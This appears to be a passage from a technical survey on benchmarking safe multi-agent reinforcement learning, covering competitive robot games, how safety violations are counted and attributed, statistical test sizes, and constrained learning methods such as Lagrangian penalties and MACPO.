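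*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) describes real two-drone races in which a crash that puts both drones out counts as a draw. If the training reward followed the same rule, a drone that was certain to lose would do better by causing such a crash.

### A game that a safety violation ends

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes safety part of the game's rules. Two Unitree Go2 robots, four-legged and about the size of a dog, start at opposite ends of a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide. Each tries to reach the other's touchdown line first. The winner gets 1 point and the loser −1.

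Each robot $i$ has two safety margins, which become negative when something goes wrong. One, $g^i$, concerns the robot alone and measures its distance from the ground and from the edge of the field. The other, $g^{i,c}$, measures its distance from the opponent. The robot violates safety when the smaller of the two is negative:

$$\min\{\,g^i,\; g^{i,c}\,\} < 0.$$

Any violation ends the game. A robot loses if it falls or leaves the field. A collision is a violation by both robots, so the one moving faster towards the other on contact is at fault and loses. For example, if A moves towards B at 2 metres per second and B moves towards A at 1, A loses.

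Wu and colleagues call this a *safety-critical Markov game*. When a game ends in a violation, the winner gets a fixed amount $\rho$ and the loser gets $-\rho$. Exactly one robot is at fault, so the two rewards add up to zero, as they do after a touchdown, and the whole game is zero-sum. If a collision instead gave both robots $-\rho$, the total would be $-2\rho$ and both would share an interest in avoiding it, as the robots at the doorway do.

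Making the game zero-sum solves a problem that the doorway left open. There, different equilibria gave each robot different rewards, so no single number could serve as a target. A two-player zero-sum game of this kind has a *value*, the average payoff that each player can guarantee against any opponent. In the symmetric touchdown game the value is zero. A policy's *exploitability* is how far it falls short of the value against the opponent that does most damage to it:

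$$\text{expl}(\pi_i) = V_i^* - \min_{\pi_{-i}} J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

where $V_i^*$ is the value of the game to player $i$ and $J_i$ is its expected payoff. A robot that beats most opponents but always falls for one particular feint is highly exploitable. Its average win rate would hide this.

Wu and colleagues estimated how badly each policy could be beaten by testing it against the policies in their tournament, since nobody can try every possible opponent. For each policy, they took the opponent that did best against it and subtracted that opponent's share of losses from its share of wins. Without draws, a result of 0.11 means that the opponent won 55.5% of the games. These figures are lower bounds, because an opponent trained specifically to beat a policy might do better.

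### What the safety filter changed

The paper's method, Safety to Competence (S2C), first trains a safety filter against an adversary that tries to make the robot fall, leave the field or collide. When the filter predicts that the robot's next action is unsafe, it searches for a similar action that is safe. If it finds none, it switches to a learned emergency manoeuvre. Once the filter is trained, the robot learns to play the game with the filter running, and keeps the same filter afterwards.

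Wu and colleagues prove that, despite this separation, when two robots are in equilibrium with perfect filters on, neither can gain by switching alone to another safe policy. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. If a better safe policy existed for one robot, its filter would let that policy through, so the robot could have made the same gain with the filter on, and the two wouldn't have been in equilibrium. The proof covers only opponents that also keep to safe actions.

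For comparison, the researchers trained robots with four standard approaches. One ended the training episode when a violation occurred, and another added a penalty to the reward. The other two set a limit on violations. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) enforced the limit at each policy update, while the other approach adjusted the weight of the penalty. The researchers then tested each robot without the filter and with it switched on only for the test. In the asymmetric version of the game, one robot attacks and the other defends until time runs out.

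| Training method | Symmetric: wins | Symmetric: safe games | Asymmetric: wins | Asymmetric: safe games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Ending the episode | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| – with filter added | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| – with filter added | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
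| – with filter added | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |
| Adjusted penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| – with filter added | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training made every robot safer but hardly changed how often it won. In the asymmetric game, it lowered the win rates of three of the four methods by 10 to 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that a robot trained without the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions, and the constant corrections ruin its play. Benchmarks should therefore train robots with the filter on, or the results will make filters look worse than they are.

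The strongest opponent in the tournament had a net win rate of 0.11 against S2C and between 0.54 and 0.75 against the other methods. S2C was itself the strongest of the opponents, so the other methods' scores may mostly reflect how badly they lost to it. Training a new opponent against each finished policy would be a fairer test.

The learned filter is not perfect either. S2C robots still broke a safety rule in 10% of symmetric games and 12% of asymmetric ones.

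The researchers also had the robots play against a person, with ten trials for each method in each role. S2C scored a touchdown in seven trials as attacker and stopped the person in seven as defender. The robot trained by ending episodes scored in five trials and stopped the person in six, one fewer than S2C. The CPO robot committed no violations in its ten trials as defender, but it never stopped the person because it only wandered across the field. Its perfect safety record is therefore of little value, like that of the robots that never got through SocialGym's roundabout.

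### What each design encourages

When safety is a term in the reward, a robot will risk a crash if it stands to gain enough. The designer has to choose how much weight to give safety, and the right weight depends on who gets the penalty. In the drone races, the penalty applies to both drones in a collision. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* describes problems with a similar reward in a car-racing game. The agent lost points for every collision, regardless of fault. It sometimes braked for no good reason or gave way when a rival approached, and the developers worried that opponents would learn to take advantage of this.

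The touchdown rule removes that incentive, since a robot that charges into its opponent loses. But a collision now benefits the robot that isn't at fault. Suppose robot A is running for the line at 2 metres per second and robot B steps sideways into its path. B has almost no speed towards A, so A counts as at fault and B wins, even though B's step caused the crash.

Wu and colleagues don't test whether robots learn to do this, so what follows is analysis of the rules and not a finding. Suppose B is about to concede a touchdown, which would give it −1. It can instead force a collision, and with probability $p$ the referee will find A at fault. Forcing the collision is better for B if

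$$p\rho - (1-p)\rho > -1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\rho}\Big).$$

Raising the stake $\rho$ would not stop this. B can win the stake as well as lose it, so the required probability never rises above one half. The alternative is to end the game at a collision, giving the robot at fault $-\rho$ and the other robot nothing. B then needs $p > 1 - 1/\rho$.

| Stake $\rho$ | Chance of success B needs if the other robot's fault earns it $\rho$ | Chance B needs if it earns nothing |
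|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 45% | 90% |

In an even game, B expects 0 from playing on. Under the original rule, B therefore gains on average by provoking a collision if the attempt works more than half the time. Under the alternative rule, B never gains this way, but the game is no longer zero-sum, so it may have no single value from which to measure exploitability.

A perfect filter would also prevent provocation, because it would allow only actions that stay safe whatever the opponent does. If a learned filter fails in one game in ten, an opponent can try to provoke those failures. The filter also treats every collision as a failure, even one that would be the opponent's fault, so a filtered robot may jump out of the way of a charging rival when it could have stood still and won.

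Research on testing self-driving cars provides some evidence that agents can learn to provoke crashes for which another driver is responsible. In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), an attacking car earns reward by luring the tested car into a crash for which the tested car is responsible, and loses reward if it is responsible itself. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that its trained adversaries consistently found feasible collisions of this kind. These researchers wanted such crashes, but a contest that rewards players when their opponent is at fault gives them the same incentive. People seem to exploit such rules too. In *Analysis and demonstration of the penalty system's flaw*, a post on a racing-game forum, GT_Alex74 claims that players could exploit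 the game's automatic collision penalties and that one was already doing so in daily races.

Changing who is at fault for a collision may only replace one loophole with another. *Does bilevel optimization result in more competitive racing behavior?* (2024) makes the car behind responsible for avoiding a collision unless the two are side by side, which could encourage the leader to brake suddenly. Motor racing also has a rule that restricts manoeuvres rather than assigning fault for a crash. In the version that *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) describes, a defending car may make only one sideways move to block an attacker. A touchdown game could similarly limit late steps into a runner's path.

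A benchmark can also tolerate some contact and disqualify any agent that exceeds the limit. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) does this when evaluating agents for a car-racing game, moving an agent to last place if it spends too long touching other cars or off the course. The limits come from the worst of five runs of an existing agent, GT Sophy, so GT Sophy passes by definition. Contact below the limit is not penalized, so an agent trained under such a rule might learn to bump other cars when it gains the most from doing so, up to the limit.

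Whichever rule a contest uses, it should report the win rate separately for each way of winning. In the symmetric touchdown game, the eight methods other than S2C broke a safety rule in about 19% of their games on average. Some of S2C's wins therefore probably came from opponents falling, leaving the field or running into S2C's robot, but its 76.5% win rate doesn't show how many.

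## Defining and counting a violation

Counting violations requires deciding what counts as an unsafe event, which agent to attribute it to, what to divide the count by, and whether to include training as well as testing. Papers make these choices differently but often give the results the same name. *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the violation rate as the share of test episodes with any unsafe step. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) defines it as the share of training episodes whose total cost exceeds a threshold, so an episode with a few unsafe steps may not count.

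### The unsafe event

Contact between two bodies is the obvious event to count, but researchers detect it in different ways. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, call an agent safe only while its centre stays at least two robot radii plus a margin from every other agent's centre, so a near miss inside the margin is a violation. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* counts a collision when the boxes around two objects touch. These boxes can be too big. In the driving simulator CARLA, the boxes around light poles extend over the lane, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), and the paper's cars sometimes hit them because they couldn't observe the poles.

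Some programs infer contact from a failure to move. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested this method on simulated indoor robots that follow written instructions. Their simulator flags a collision when an obstacle shortens a commanded step, while the inference method flags a forward step only if the robot hardly moves. In the usual setting, robots slide along obstacles and keep moving. The inference method missed contact in 78% to 88% of the episodes in which the simulator flagged it. For one navigation program, the inference method found contact in 6% of successful runs, while the simulator found it in 42%.

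A cost of 1 per unsafe step is the same for a scrape and a full-speed crash. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measures severity by an agent's change in velocity on impact, while *ReactBench-AD* (2026) uses the tested car's own speed at contact. Two cars that brush mirrors while travelling side by side at 30 metres per second would have a high contact speed but almost no change in velocity.

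The definition may also leave out an important danger. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' *SAGE* (2026), three simulated robots carry a load together. Adding a safety filter to a standard learning method cut collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 unsafe steps per thousand, but the rate of dropped loads rose from 16% to 37%. A benchmark that counted only collisions would record a large gain in safety, though a person walking beside the load might be less safe.

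### One data set, four measures

Suppose four agents run 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. In each of ten episodes, two agents collide once and touch for five steps, and each incurs a cost of 1 per step of contact. The cost of agent $i$ at step $t$ of episode $k$ is $c^i_{k,t}$, with $K$ episodes, $n$ agents and $T$ steps per episode. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An *agent-episode* is one agent's part in one episode, so this example has 400.

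| Measure | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per agent-episode | $\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k,i,t} c^i_{k,t}$ | 100 / 400 | 0.25 |
| Episode violation rate | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \mathbf{1}[\exists\, i,t: c^i_{k,t}>0]$ | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Unsafe share of agent-episodes | $\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k,i} \mathbf{1}[\exists\, t: c^i_{k,t}>0]$ | 20 / 400 | 5% |
| Violations per step | $\frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k,t} \mathbf{1}[\exists\, i: c^i_{k,t}>0]$ | 50 / 100,000 | 0.05% |

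The mean cost of 0.25 is well within a budget of 1 per agent. If every collision lasts five steps, that budget allows 40 collisions in 100 episodes, which few people would call safe. A designer who wants at most one collision per 100 episodes would do better to count each collision once, however long it lasts. One collision between two agents in 100 episodes then gives a mean cost of 2/400, or 0.005.

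The mean can also hide a dangerous agent. If one agent takes part in all ten collisions, its mean cost is 0.5 and the other three average about 0.17. With a budget of 0.4 per agent, the group's mean is within budget even though that agent exceeds it.

Wang and colleagues' episode rate suits a setting where any collision is a failure of the whole system. It tends to rise with the number of agents, even if each agent is as careful as before. Zhang and colleagues instead report the share of agent-episodes that stay safe. If there are $n$ agents and a share $p$ of agent-episodes is unsafe, the episode rate is between $p$ and $np$, or at most $np/2$ if every violation involves at least two agents. In Zhang and colleagues' test with four agents and four obstacles, fewer than half of the agent-episodes were safe without a filter, so more than half of the episodes, and possibly all, contained a violation.

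When the number of agents varies between scenes, the collision rate also depends on whether it is averaged over scenes or over agents. Two colliding cars are 100% of the cars in a two-car scene but 20% in a ten-car scene. Averaging the two scenes gives 60%, while pooling the cars gives 4 out of 12, or 33%. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* reports both averages because averaging over scenes gives more weight to each car in a small scene.

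Rates per step look reassuringly small. In the example, 0.5 steps per thousand are unsafe, the same rate as for the best method in *SAGE*, but one episode in ten contains a crash. The total cost of an episode also depends on the length of a time step. If a simulator divides each second into twice as many steps, the same physical contact lasts ten steps instead of five, and the mean cost doubles. The share of episodes that contain a crash stays the same, so it is a sensible measure for Wang and colleagues, whose simulators allow the time step to vary.

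It helps to count collisions as well as unsafe steps. Pham and colleagues treat an unbroken run of unsafe steps as one event. They added a guard that turns a robot away from obstacles, and for one navigation program it cut unsafe steps from 18.1 to 3.2 per episode. The number of events barely changed, from 2.60 to 2.65, because the guard replaced long contacts with a wall with short ones.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that expected cost does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. They propose finding the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and averaging it across episodes. If the agents in the example touched five separate times for one step each, the mean cost would still be 0.25, but the longest run in those episodes would fall from five steps to one.

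### Who pays for a collision

So far, each collision has counted against both agents. Other rules for assigning collisions to agents change two of the measures, even when the crashes are the same. The numbers below are for the case where each collision harms exactly one agent and one agent is at fault.

| Who pays | Mean cost | Unsafe agent-episodes | What an agent with its own goal learns |
|---|---|---|---|
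| Both colliding agents | 0.25 | 5% | To avoid contact, including contact that others would cause |
| The one harmed | 0.125 | 2.5% | To protect itself, with no reason to spare others |
| The one at fault | 0.125 | 2.5% | To stay on the right side of the fault rule |
| All four agents | 0.5 | 10% | To prevent any collision it can influence |

The episode rate and the step rate don't depend on which agent a violation is counted against, as long as it is counted against at least one, so they are safer to compare across benchmarks with different rules.

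Counting a collision against both agents requires no judgement about fault, but it can teach a careful agent to make way for a reckless one, as in Sony AI's racing game. It also fails to separate the crashes a policy causes from those caused by others. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* breaks down 15 collisions between its policy's car and other vehicles. The car failed to yield at a four-way stop in two, was passing in the oncoming lane in three, and side-swiped or was side-swiped in five. In three more, a background vehicle hit it from behind, and in one a background vehicle drove into oncoming traffic and hit it head-on. The last scenario began with the car already in a collision. The policy was therefore at fault in at most ten of the 15 collisions.

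If a benchmark penalizes each agent only for the harm it suffers, the heaviest vehicle has the least reason to be careful. Suppose each vehicle's penalty is its own change in velocity. When a truck hits a car with a tenth of its mass, conservation of momentum makes the truck's change in velocity a tenth of the car's, so its penalty is too.

Charging all four agents protects bystanders but, like any common cost, gives each agent little to learn from in a large group.

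Driving benchmarks often penalize only collisions that are the tested car's fault. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, holds the car responsible for hitting a stopped vehicle, a vehicle ahead, or a vehicle in the next lane while changing lanes. The car isn't penalized if another vehicle hits it from behind or while it is standing still. *ReactBench-AD* starts from a similar rule in another benchmark, NAVSIM, but no longer excuses a collision as a hit from behind if the tested car reversed into the other vehicle.

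Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, use fault in training, with cars and trucks that each have their own destination and reward. When vehicles $i$ and $j$ collide, $i$ is at fault if

$$(p_j - p_i)^\top f_j > \tfrac{1}{2}\ell_j,$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the positions, $f_j$ is the direction $j$ faces and $\ell_j$ is its length. In words, $i$ is at fault if it is behind $j$ by more than half of $j$'s length. If neither vehicle is clearly behind the other, both pay. Qiu and colleagues say this rule was important for stable training and good performance. A likely reason is that a driver can do little about being hit from behind, so a penalty for it mostly adds noise.

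But under Qiu and colleagues' rule, a car can cut in and cause a crash without being penalised. Suppose car A squeezes into a gap and car B, which has no time to brake, hits it from behind. The rule penalises only B. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) has a rule under which A would be at fault if it was still changing lanes, meaning that it overlapped two lanes and had drifted sideways by more than 0.3 metres. B would probably be at fault too, for closing in on a car ahead. Two benchmarks could thus train quite different merging behaviour from the same crash. Unlike the rule in the four-legged robots' game, neither rule rewards the innocent party, so A gains nothing from the crash itself, but it keeps whatever it gained by cutting in.

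Training requires a single rule for deciding which agents a violation counts against, but the results can use others too. If the benchmark records which agents touched, along with their positions and velocities just before contact, it can report both involvement and fault, and other researchers can apply their own rules. The record has to go back several seconds to allow replays that look for harm to bystanders.

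### What the simulator does after contact

Ending an episode at the first crash caps the count, so a policy that would have crashed ten times gets the same count as one that would have crashed once. In the example, each collision would last one step instead of five, and the mean cost would fall from 0.25 to 0.05. The episode rate would still be 10%, so it is the better measure here.

In *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe learning, some methods cap the count by ending an episode once the cost passes the limit. Several of their reported costs are exactly 25.00, with a limit of 25. A reader could easily mistake these for methods that had learned to reach the limit without exceeding it.

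If the episode continues after a collision, the count also depends on which cars stay on the road and whether they keep moving. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* lets cars drive on after a collision. An agent gets 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 per collision, so two collisions outweigh the goal. The simulator removes cars that have arrived, so other cars can no longer hit them. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the offending car stops and becomes an obstacle. Any car that then runs into it would be at fault under the usual rule about stopped vehicles, so one mistake can add several violations to the total. Reporting the first collision in each episode separately would show how many of the later ones are consequences.

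Qiu and colleagues penalize collisions in the reward but don't simulate the impact. Their vehicles can therefore learn to avoid collisions, but a crash can't push one car into another.

Letting robots slide along obstacles, which is common practice, also hides contact. Pham and colleagues ran six published navigation programs on 1,839 episodes, first with sliding and then with any forward step into an obstacle blocked. With sliding, between 38.5% and 56.8% of each program's successful episodes contained contact. OmniNav had both the highest success rate and the highest share of successes with contact. It succeeded in 67.5% of all episodes but succeeded without contact in only about 29%, while ETP-R1 succeeded in 64.6% and without contact in 37.7%.

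When the researchers turned sliding off, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points. OmniNav's fell from 67.5% to 31.4%, so much of its success had depended on this simulator setting. Only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed with standard results on these tasks stated whether sliding was on.

These tests used one robot at a time and no moving obstacles, so they don't directly measure how agents with opposed goals behave. The flag also doesn't record force or damage. But the same setting could spoil a test in which two robots meet at a doorway. If the robots can slide around each other at the entrance, both may arrive without either having yielded, and the success rate won't reflect the conflict.

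### Unsafe proposals behind a filter

A safety filter changes the actions that reach the simulator, so the collision count describes the agents and the filter together. To describe the agents alone, a benchmark can report the *proposal violation rate*,

$$\frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k,t} \mathbf{1}\big[a^{\text{prop}}_{k,t} \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s_{k,t})\big],$$

where $a^{\text{prop}}_{k,t}$ is the joint action that the agents propose and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s_{k,t})$ is the set of joint actions that satisfy the filter's constraints in the current state.

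Li and colleagues measured this for the three robots carrying a load.

| Training method | Collision steps per 1,000 | Proposals that violate a constraint | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no filter | 127.5 | Not measured | 67.3% |
| Standard method with filter | 1.9 | 24.2% | 59.3% |
| Full *SAGE* method with filter | 0.5 | 14.2% | 71.0% |

With the filter, collisions became rare, but almost a quarter of the proposals were still unsafe, so the robots had not learned to carry the load safely by themselves. *SAGE* trains the robots so that an unsafe proposal affects learning even though the filter corrects it before they move. This lowered the proposal violation rate, but one proposal in seven still needed correction.

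A high rate matters most if the filter might fail or if a robot may later work without one. The rate is also only as good a measure as the filter's constraints allow. Li and colleagues' filter predicts one step ahead, and some collisions still happened.

Li and colleagues' robots share one reward, so none of them gains by pushing the others aside. With separate rewards, an agent might exaggerate its proposals to make the filter hold the others back, as the agents in the three-particle world could. You can't tell from the whole group's violation rate which agent is doing this. Suppose two agents' accelerations towards each other must add up to at most 1, and they propose 0.9 and 0.3. The total is too high, but either agent could have prevented that by proposing less. To get a rate for each agent, the designer first has to divide the limit between them. If each may use half, only the first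 agent's proposal is a violation.

### Violations during training

A policy that is safe at the end of training may have crashed thousands of times during training. These crashes damage nothing in a simulator, so testing the finished policy is usually enough. They matter when robots learn on real hardware, and more so when the robots have different owners, because a robot in training can wreck one that belongs to someone else.

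*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe learning, measures the average overshoot above the budget $d$ between training times $T_0$ and $T_1$:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{T_1 - T_0}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \frac{\max(0,\, \hat{C}(t) - d)}{d}\, dt,$$

where $\hat{C}(t)$ is the mean cost of an episode when the researchers evaluate the policy after $t$ steps of training. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) uses *cost regret*, the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps.

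Suppose the budget is 1 per episode, and a learner's mean cost per episode is 3 during the first half of training and 0.25 during the second. Its cumulative violation is 1, because its overshoot, counted as zero when the cost is under budget, averages 100% of the budget. Its mean cost over all of training is 1.625 per episode, so with 1,000 steps per episode its cost regret is about 0.0016 per step. A test at the end of training would measure only the cost of 0.25, which is within the budget.

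Cost regret is closer to a measure of total damage because it includes every cost incurred, while cumulative violation excludes costs within the budget. Cumulative violation is also calculated from evaluation runs, so it may leave out crashes that happen when an agent tries random actions to learn.

### How many episodes to run

Seeing no violations doesn't mean that the violation rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ per episode, the chance of seeing none in $K$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^K$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound,

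$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/K} \approx \frac{3}{K}.$$

After 100 episodes without a violation, Wang and colleagues' default, the violation rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 episodes without a violation, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The bound is valid only if the episodes are independent, and agent-episodes generally aren't, because one collision makes at least two of them unsafe. Treating 100 episodes with four agents as 400 separate trials would shrink the bound to about 0.75% without any new evidence. The bound also applies only to the policies, partners and starting conditions tested.

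Zhang and colleagues saw no violations in 500 episodes with their filter, a result that is still consistent with a true violation rate of up to 0.6%. Their safety proof gives a stronger guarantee than the test as long as its assumptions hold, including that the robots move exactly as the filter's model predicts.

A hundred episodes per method can be too few to compare two methods. If one method has ten unsafe episodes out of 100, its 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that Pham and colleagues use, runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. If another has five, its interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. The difference could easily be due to chance, even though the second method had half as many unsafe episodes. Running both methods from the same starting positions, as Pham and colleagues did with and without their guard, makes real differences easier to detect.

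Very rare events require impractically large tests. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for drivers in the United States. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy crashes no more often than that would take about 2.4 million kilometres without a crash. The paper's test, which is large for this field, used 10,000 scenes of nine seconds each, or 25 hours of traffic.

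## Methods to run, and what each assumes about the other agents

Researchers designed most safe-learning methods for a single agent or for a team. When agents have separate goals, each method's assumptions about the other agents may not hold. A benchmark should therefore include several kinds of method, and readers need to know these assumptions to interpret the scores.

| Family | How it handles safety | What it assumes about the other agents |
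|---|---|---|
| Reward-only learning | Ignores the cost | They behave much as they did in training |
| Fixed penalty | Subtracts a chosen multiple of the cost from the reward | The same, and the agent that pays can prevent the harm |
| Lagrangian method | Adjusts that multiple during training | The same as for a fixed penalty |
| MACPO | Limits each policy update so that costs stay within budget | They share the reward and limit their own updates |
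| Constrained equilibrium methods | Look for policies that no agent can improve alone without breaking a constraint | They start from a safe joint policy and follow the same procedure |
| Leader-follower learning | One agent commits to an action and the other responds, each within its budget | The follower responds as the leader predicts |
| Safety filter | Replaces unsafe actions | They move as the filter's model predicts |

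### Learning from reward alone

The usual reward-only learner is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agents first run a batch of episodes with their current policies. For every action they took, the algorithm estimates the *advantage* $A$, which is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy earns on average from the same state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To keep the policy from changing too much at once, PPO maximises the average of

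$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" cuts this ratio off at the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a robot that enters a doorway 10% of the time gains nothing in this formula by raising that above 12% in one round.

In *independent PPO*, each agent learns from its own observations and reward and treats the others as part of the environment. In the centrally trained version, usually called MAPPO, the network that estimates future reward sees all the agents' observations during training, but each policy still acts only on its own observations after training. Sharing observations is easy when the robots have one owner, but competing companies may not want to share the data. When agents have separate rewards, MAPPO also needs a separate estimate for each agent, because training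 on one estimate of the total would teach them to maximize the total reward as a team.

It makes sense to run these learners first, without a collision penalty. If they reach their goals and rarely collide, the scene isn't dangerous enough to test a safe method.

### Penalties, fixed and adjusted

The next simplest method is to train each agent on $r_i - \lambda c_i$ with a fixed $\lambda$, repeating this for several values, such as 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. In Wu and colleagues' symmetric touchdown game, the fixed penalty produced more wins and more safe games than the automatically adjusted penalty, but in the asymmetric game the adjusted penalty won more often.

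A *Lagrangian method* adjusts the penalty during training. Each agent has its own weight $\lambda_i$, called a multiplier. After every policy update, the method measures the agent's average cost $\hat{C}_i$ and sets

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(\hat{C}_i - d_i)\big),$$

where $d_i$ is the budget and $\eta$ is a step size.

Per-agent Lagrange multipliers work badly if the benchmark assigns the cost to the wrong agent. Suppose car A can cut in ahead of car B. Cutting in earns A 1 point per episode but forces B to brake hard, which raises B's cost from 0 to 5. Each car has a cost limit of 1, the step size is 0.1, and the benchmark assigns the cost only to the car that suffers the harm. B's multiplier then rises by $0.1 \times (5-1) = 0.4$ per update. A's cost is 0, so its multiplier stays at $\max(0,\, 0 - 0.1) = 0$ throughout training.

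Suppose B can lower its cost to 1 by driving more slowly, but loses 6 points of reward by doing so. B will slow down once its multiplier exceeds $6/4 = 1.5$, which happens after four updates. Its cost then equals its budget, so its multiplier stays at 1.6 and training seems to have converged. Both cars are within budget, but A still cuts in every time, and B has given up 6 points because of a manoeuvre that earns A only 1.

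If B cannot lower its cost, its multiplier keeps rising. After 1,000 updates the multiplier is 400, and the reward has almost no influence on what B learns.

If the benchmark assigns the cost to both cars, A's multiplier is 0.4 after the first update. Cutting in then earns 1 point but incurs a penalty of 2, so A stops. Its cost drops to 0, and its multiplier falls by 0.1 per update until it is below 0.2, where the point for cutting in again exceeds the penalty. If A always switches completely to whichever behaviour is better, it settles into a cycle of five updates and cuts in during one of them. Its average cost over the cycle is 1, which equals its budget.

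If a researcher keeps only the final policy, the car will either never cut in or always cut in, depending on when training stopped. Real learners change more gradually, so the swings should be smaller, but testing several policies saved late in training is still worthwhile. The method of Hazra and colleagues, which rewards an agent for staying clear of the limit, might also help.

Gu and colleagues' MAPPO-Lagrangian combines multipliers with centrally trained PPO. The agents update one at a time in random order, and each takes account of the changes made by those before it. The published pseudocode resets an agent's multipliers to zero at the start of each of its turns, which is odd and worth checking against the released code before reimplementing the method. In the experiments an agent took five gradient steps per turn, so under the simplified rule above B's multiplier would climb to 2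 and then drop back to 0.

### MACPO

The same paper introduced Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), which aims to keep the agents within budget throughout training. Each iteration has four steps.

1. The agents run episodes with their current policies, and the method estimates the advantages for the shared reward and for each agent's costs.
2. It puts the agents in random order.
3. The first agent picks a new policy that improves the shared reward as much as possible, while staying close to its old policy and keeping its predicted cost within budget.
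4. Each of the other agents then does the same in turn, taking the new policies of the earlier agents as given.

Gu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this procedure, the reward never falls from one iteration to the next and every agent stays within its budgets.

The proof about the reward needs the agents to share it. For two agents it uses the identity

$$A(s, a^1, a^2) = A^1(s, a^1) + A^2(s, a^1, a^2).$$

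The advantage of the joint action is what the first agent's action adds, plus what the second agent's action adds given the first agent's action. Each agent can keep its own term from being negative by leaving its policy unchanged. So the sum can't be negative either, and after a correction for how far the policies move, the total reward can't fall.

All of these terms come from one reward function. Suppose cutting in earns A 1 point but delays B, which loses 3. With the summed reward, A's term is −2 and A doesn't cut in. With separate rewards, A's term is +1, and the proof doesn't account for B's loss. B's next update may recover some of that loss by reducing A's reward, so neither agent is sure to improve over the whole iteration.

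The proof about costs doesn't involve the reward. It uses the bound

$$C_i(\bar\pi) \;\le\; C_i(\pi) + L_i(\bar\pi_i) + \nu_i \sum_{h} D(\pi_h, \bar\pi_h), \qquad \nu_i = \frac{4\gamma \max|A_i^c|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the old joint policy, $\bar\pi$ is the new one, and $L_i$ is the change in cost predicted from agent $i$'s own new policy. $D$ is the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence between a policy's old and new versions over all states, and $A_i^c$ is the advantage for agent $i$'s cost. The other agents' new policies matter only through $D$, so each agent keeps its own step small enough that no other agent's cost can go over budget.

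This part could still hold if the agents had separate rewards, but only if they start within their budgets and each restricts its own learning to protect the others. A designer who trains all the agents together can impose this restriction. Companies that train their cars separately would have to agree to it and tell one another how much of their budgets they have left.

The guaranteed version also learns very slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost advantage of at most 1, $\nu_i$ is 39,600. If the tightest budget has 1 unit to spare, all the policies together may move by a total of about 0.000025 per iteration. Even if one agent uses this whole allowance, the mean of a normally distributed motor command moves by only 0.7% of its standard deviation.

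The practical algorithm therefore limits the average distance instead of the largest one and uses linear approximations of the reward and cost. An update can then exceed a budget, and when that happens, the agent takes a step that only reduces its cost. The proof doesn't cover this version, and the experiments began with unsafe policies.

In those 2021 experiments, Gu and colleagues ran MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on split robots from their two suites, with five random seeds. Both methods reduced the cost to zero or nearly zero. MACPO reduced it more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward. On the Ant tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian outperformed MAPPO, which has no constraints. HAPPO, which also updates the agents one at a time but ignores costs, earned the highest reward on every task.

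All three baselines ignored costs. The experiments show that the two new methods can satisfy a constraint on these tasks, but a well-chosen fixed penalty might have done just as well.

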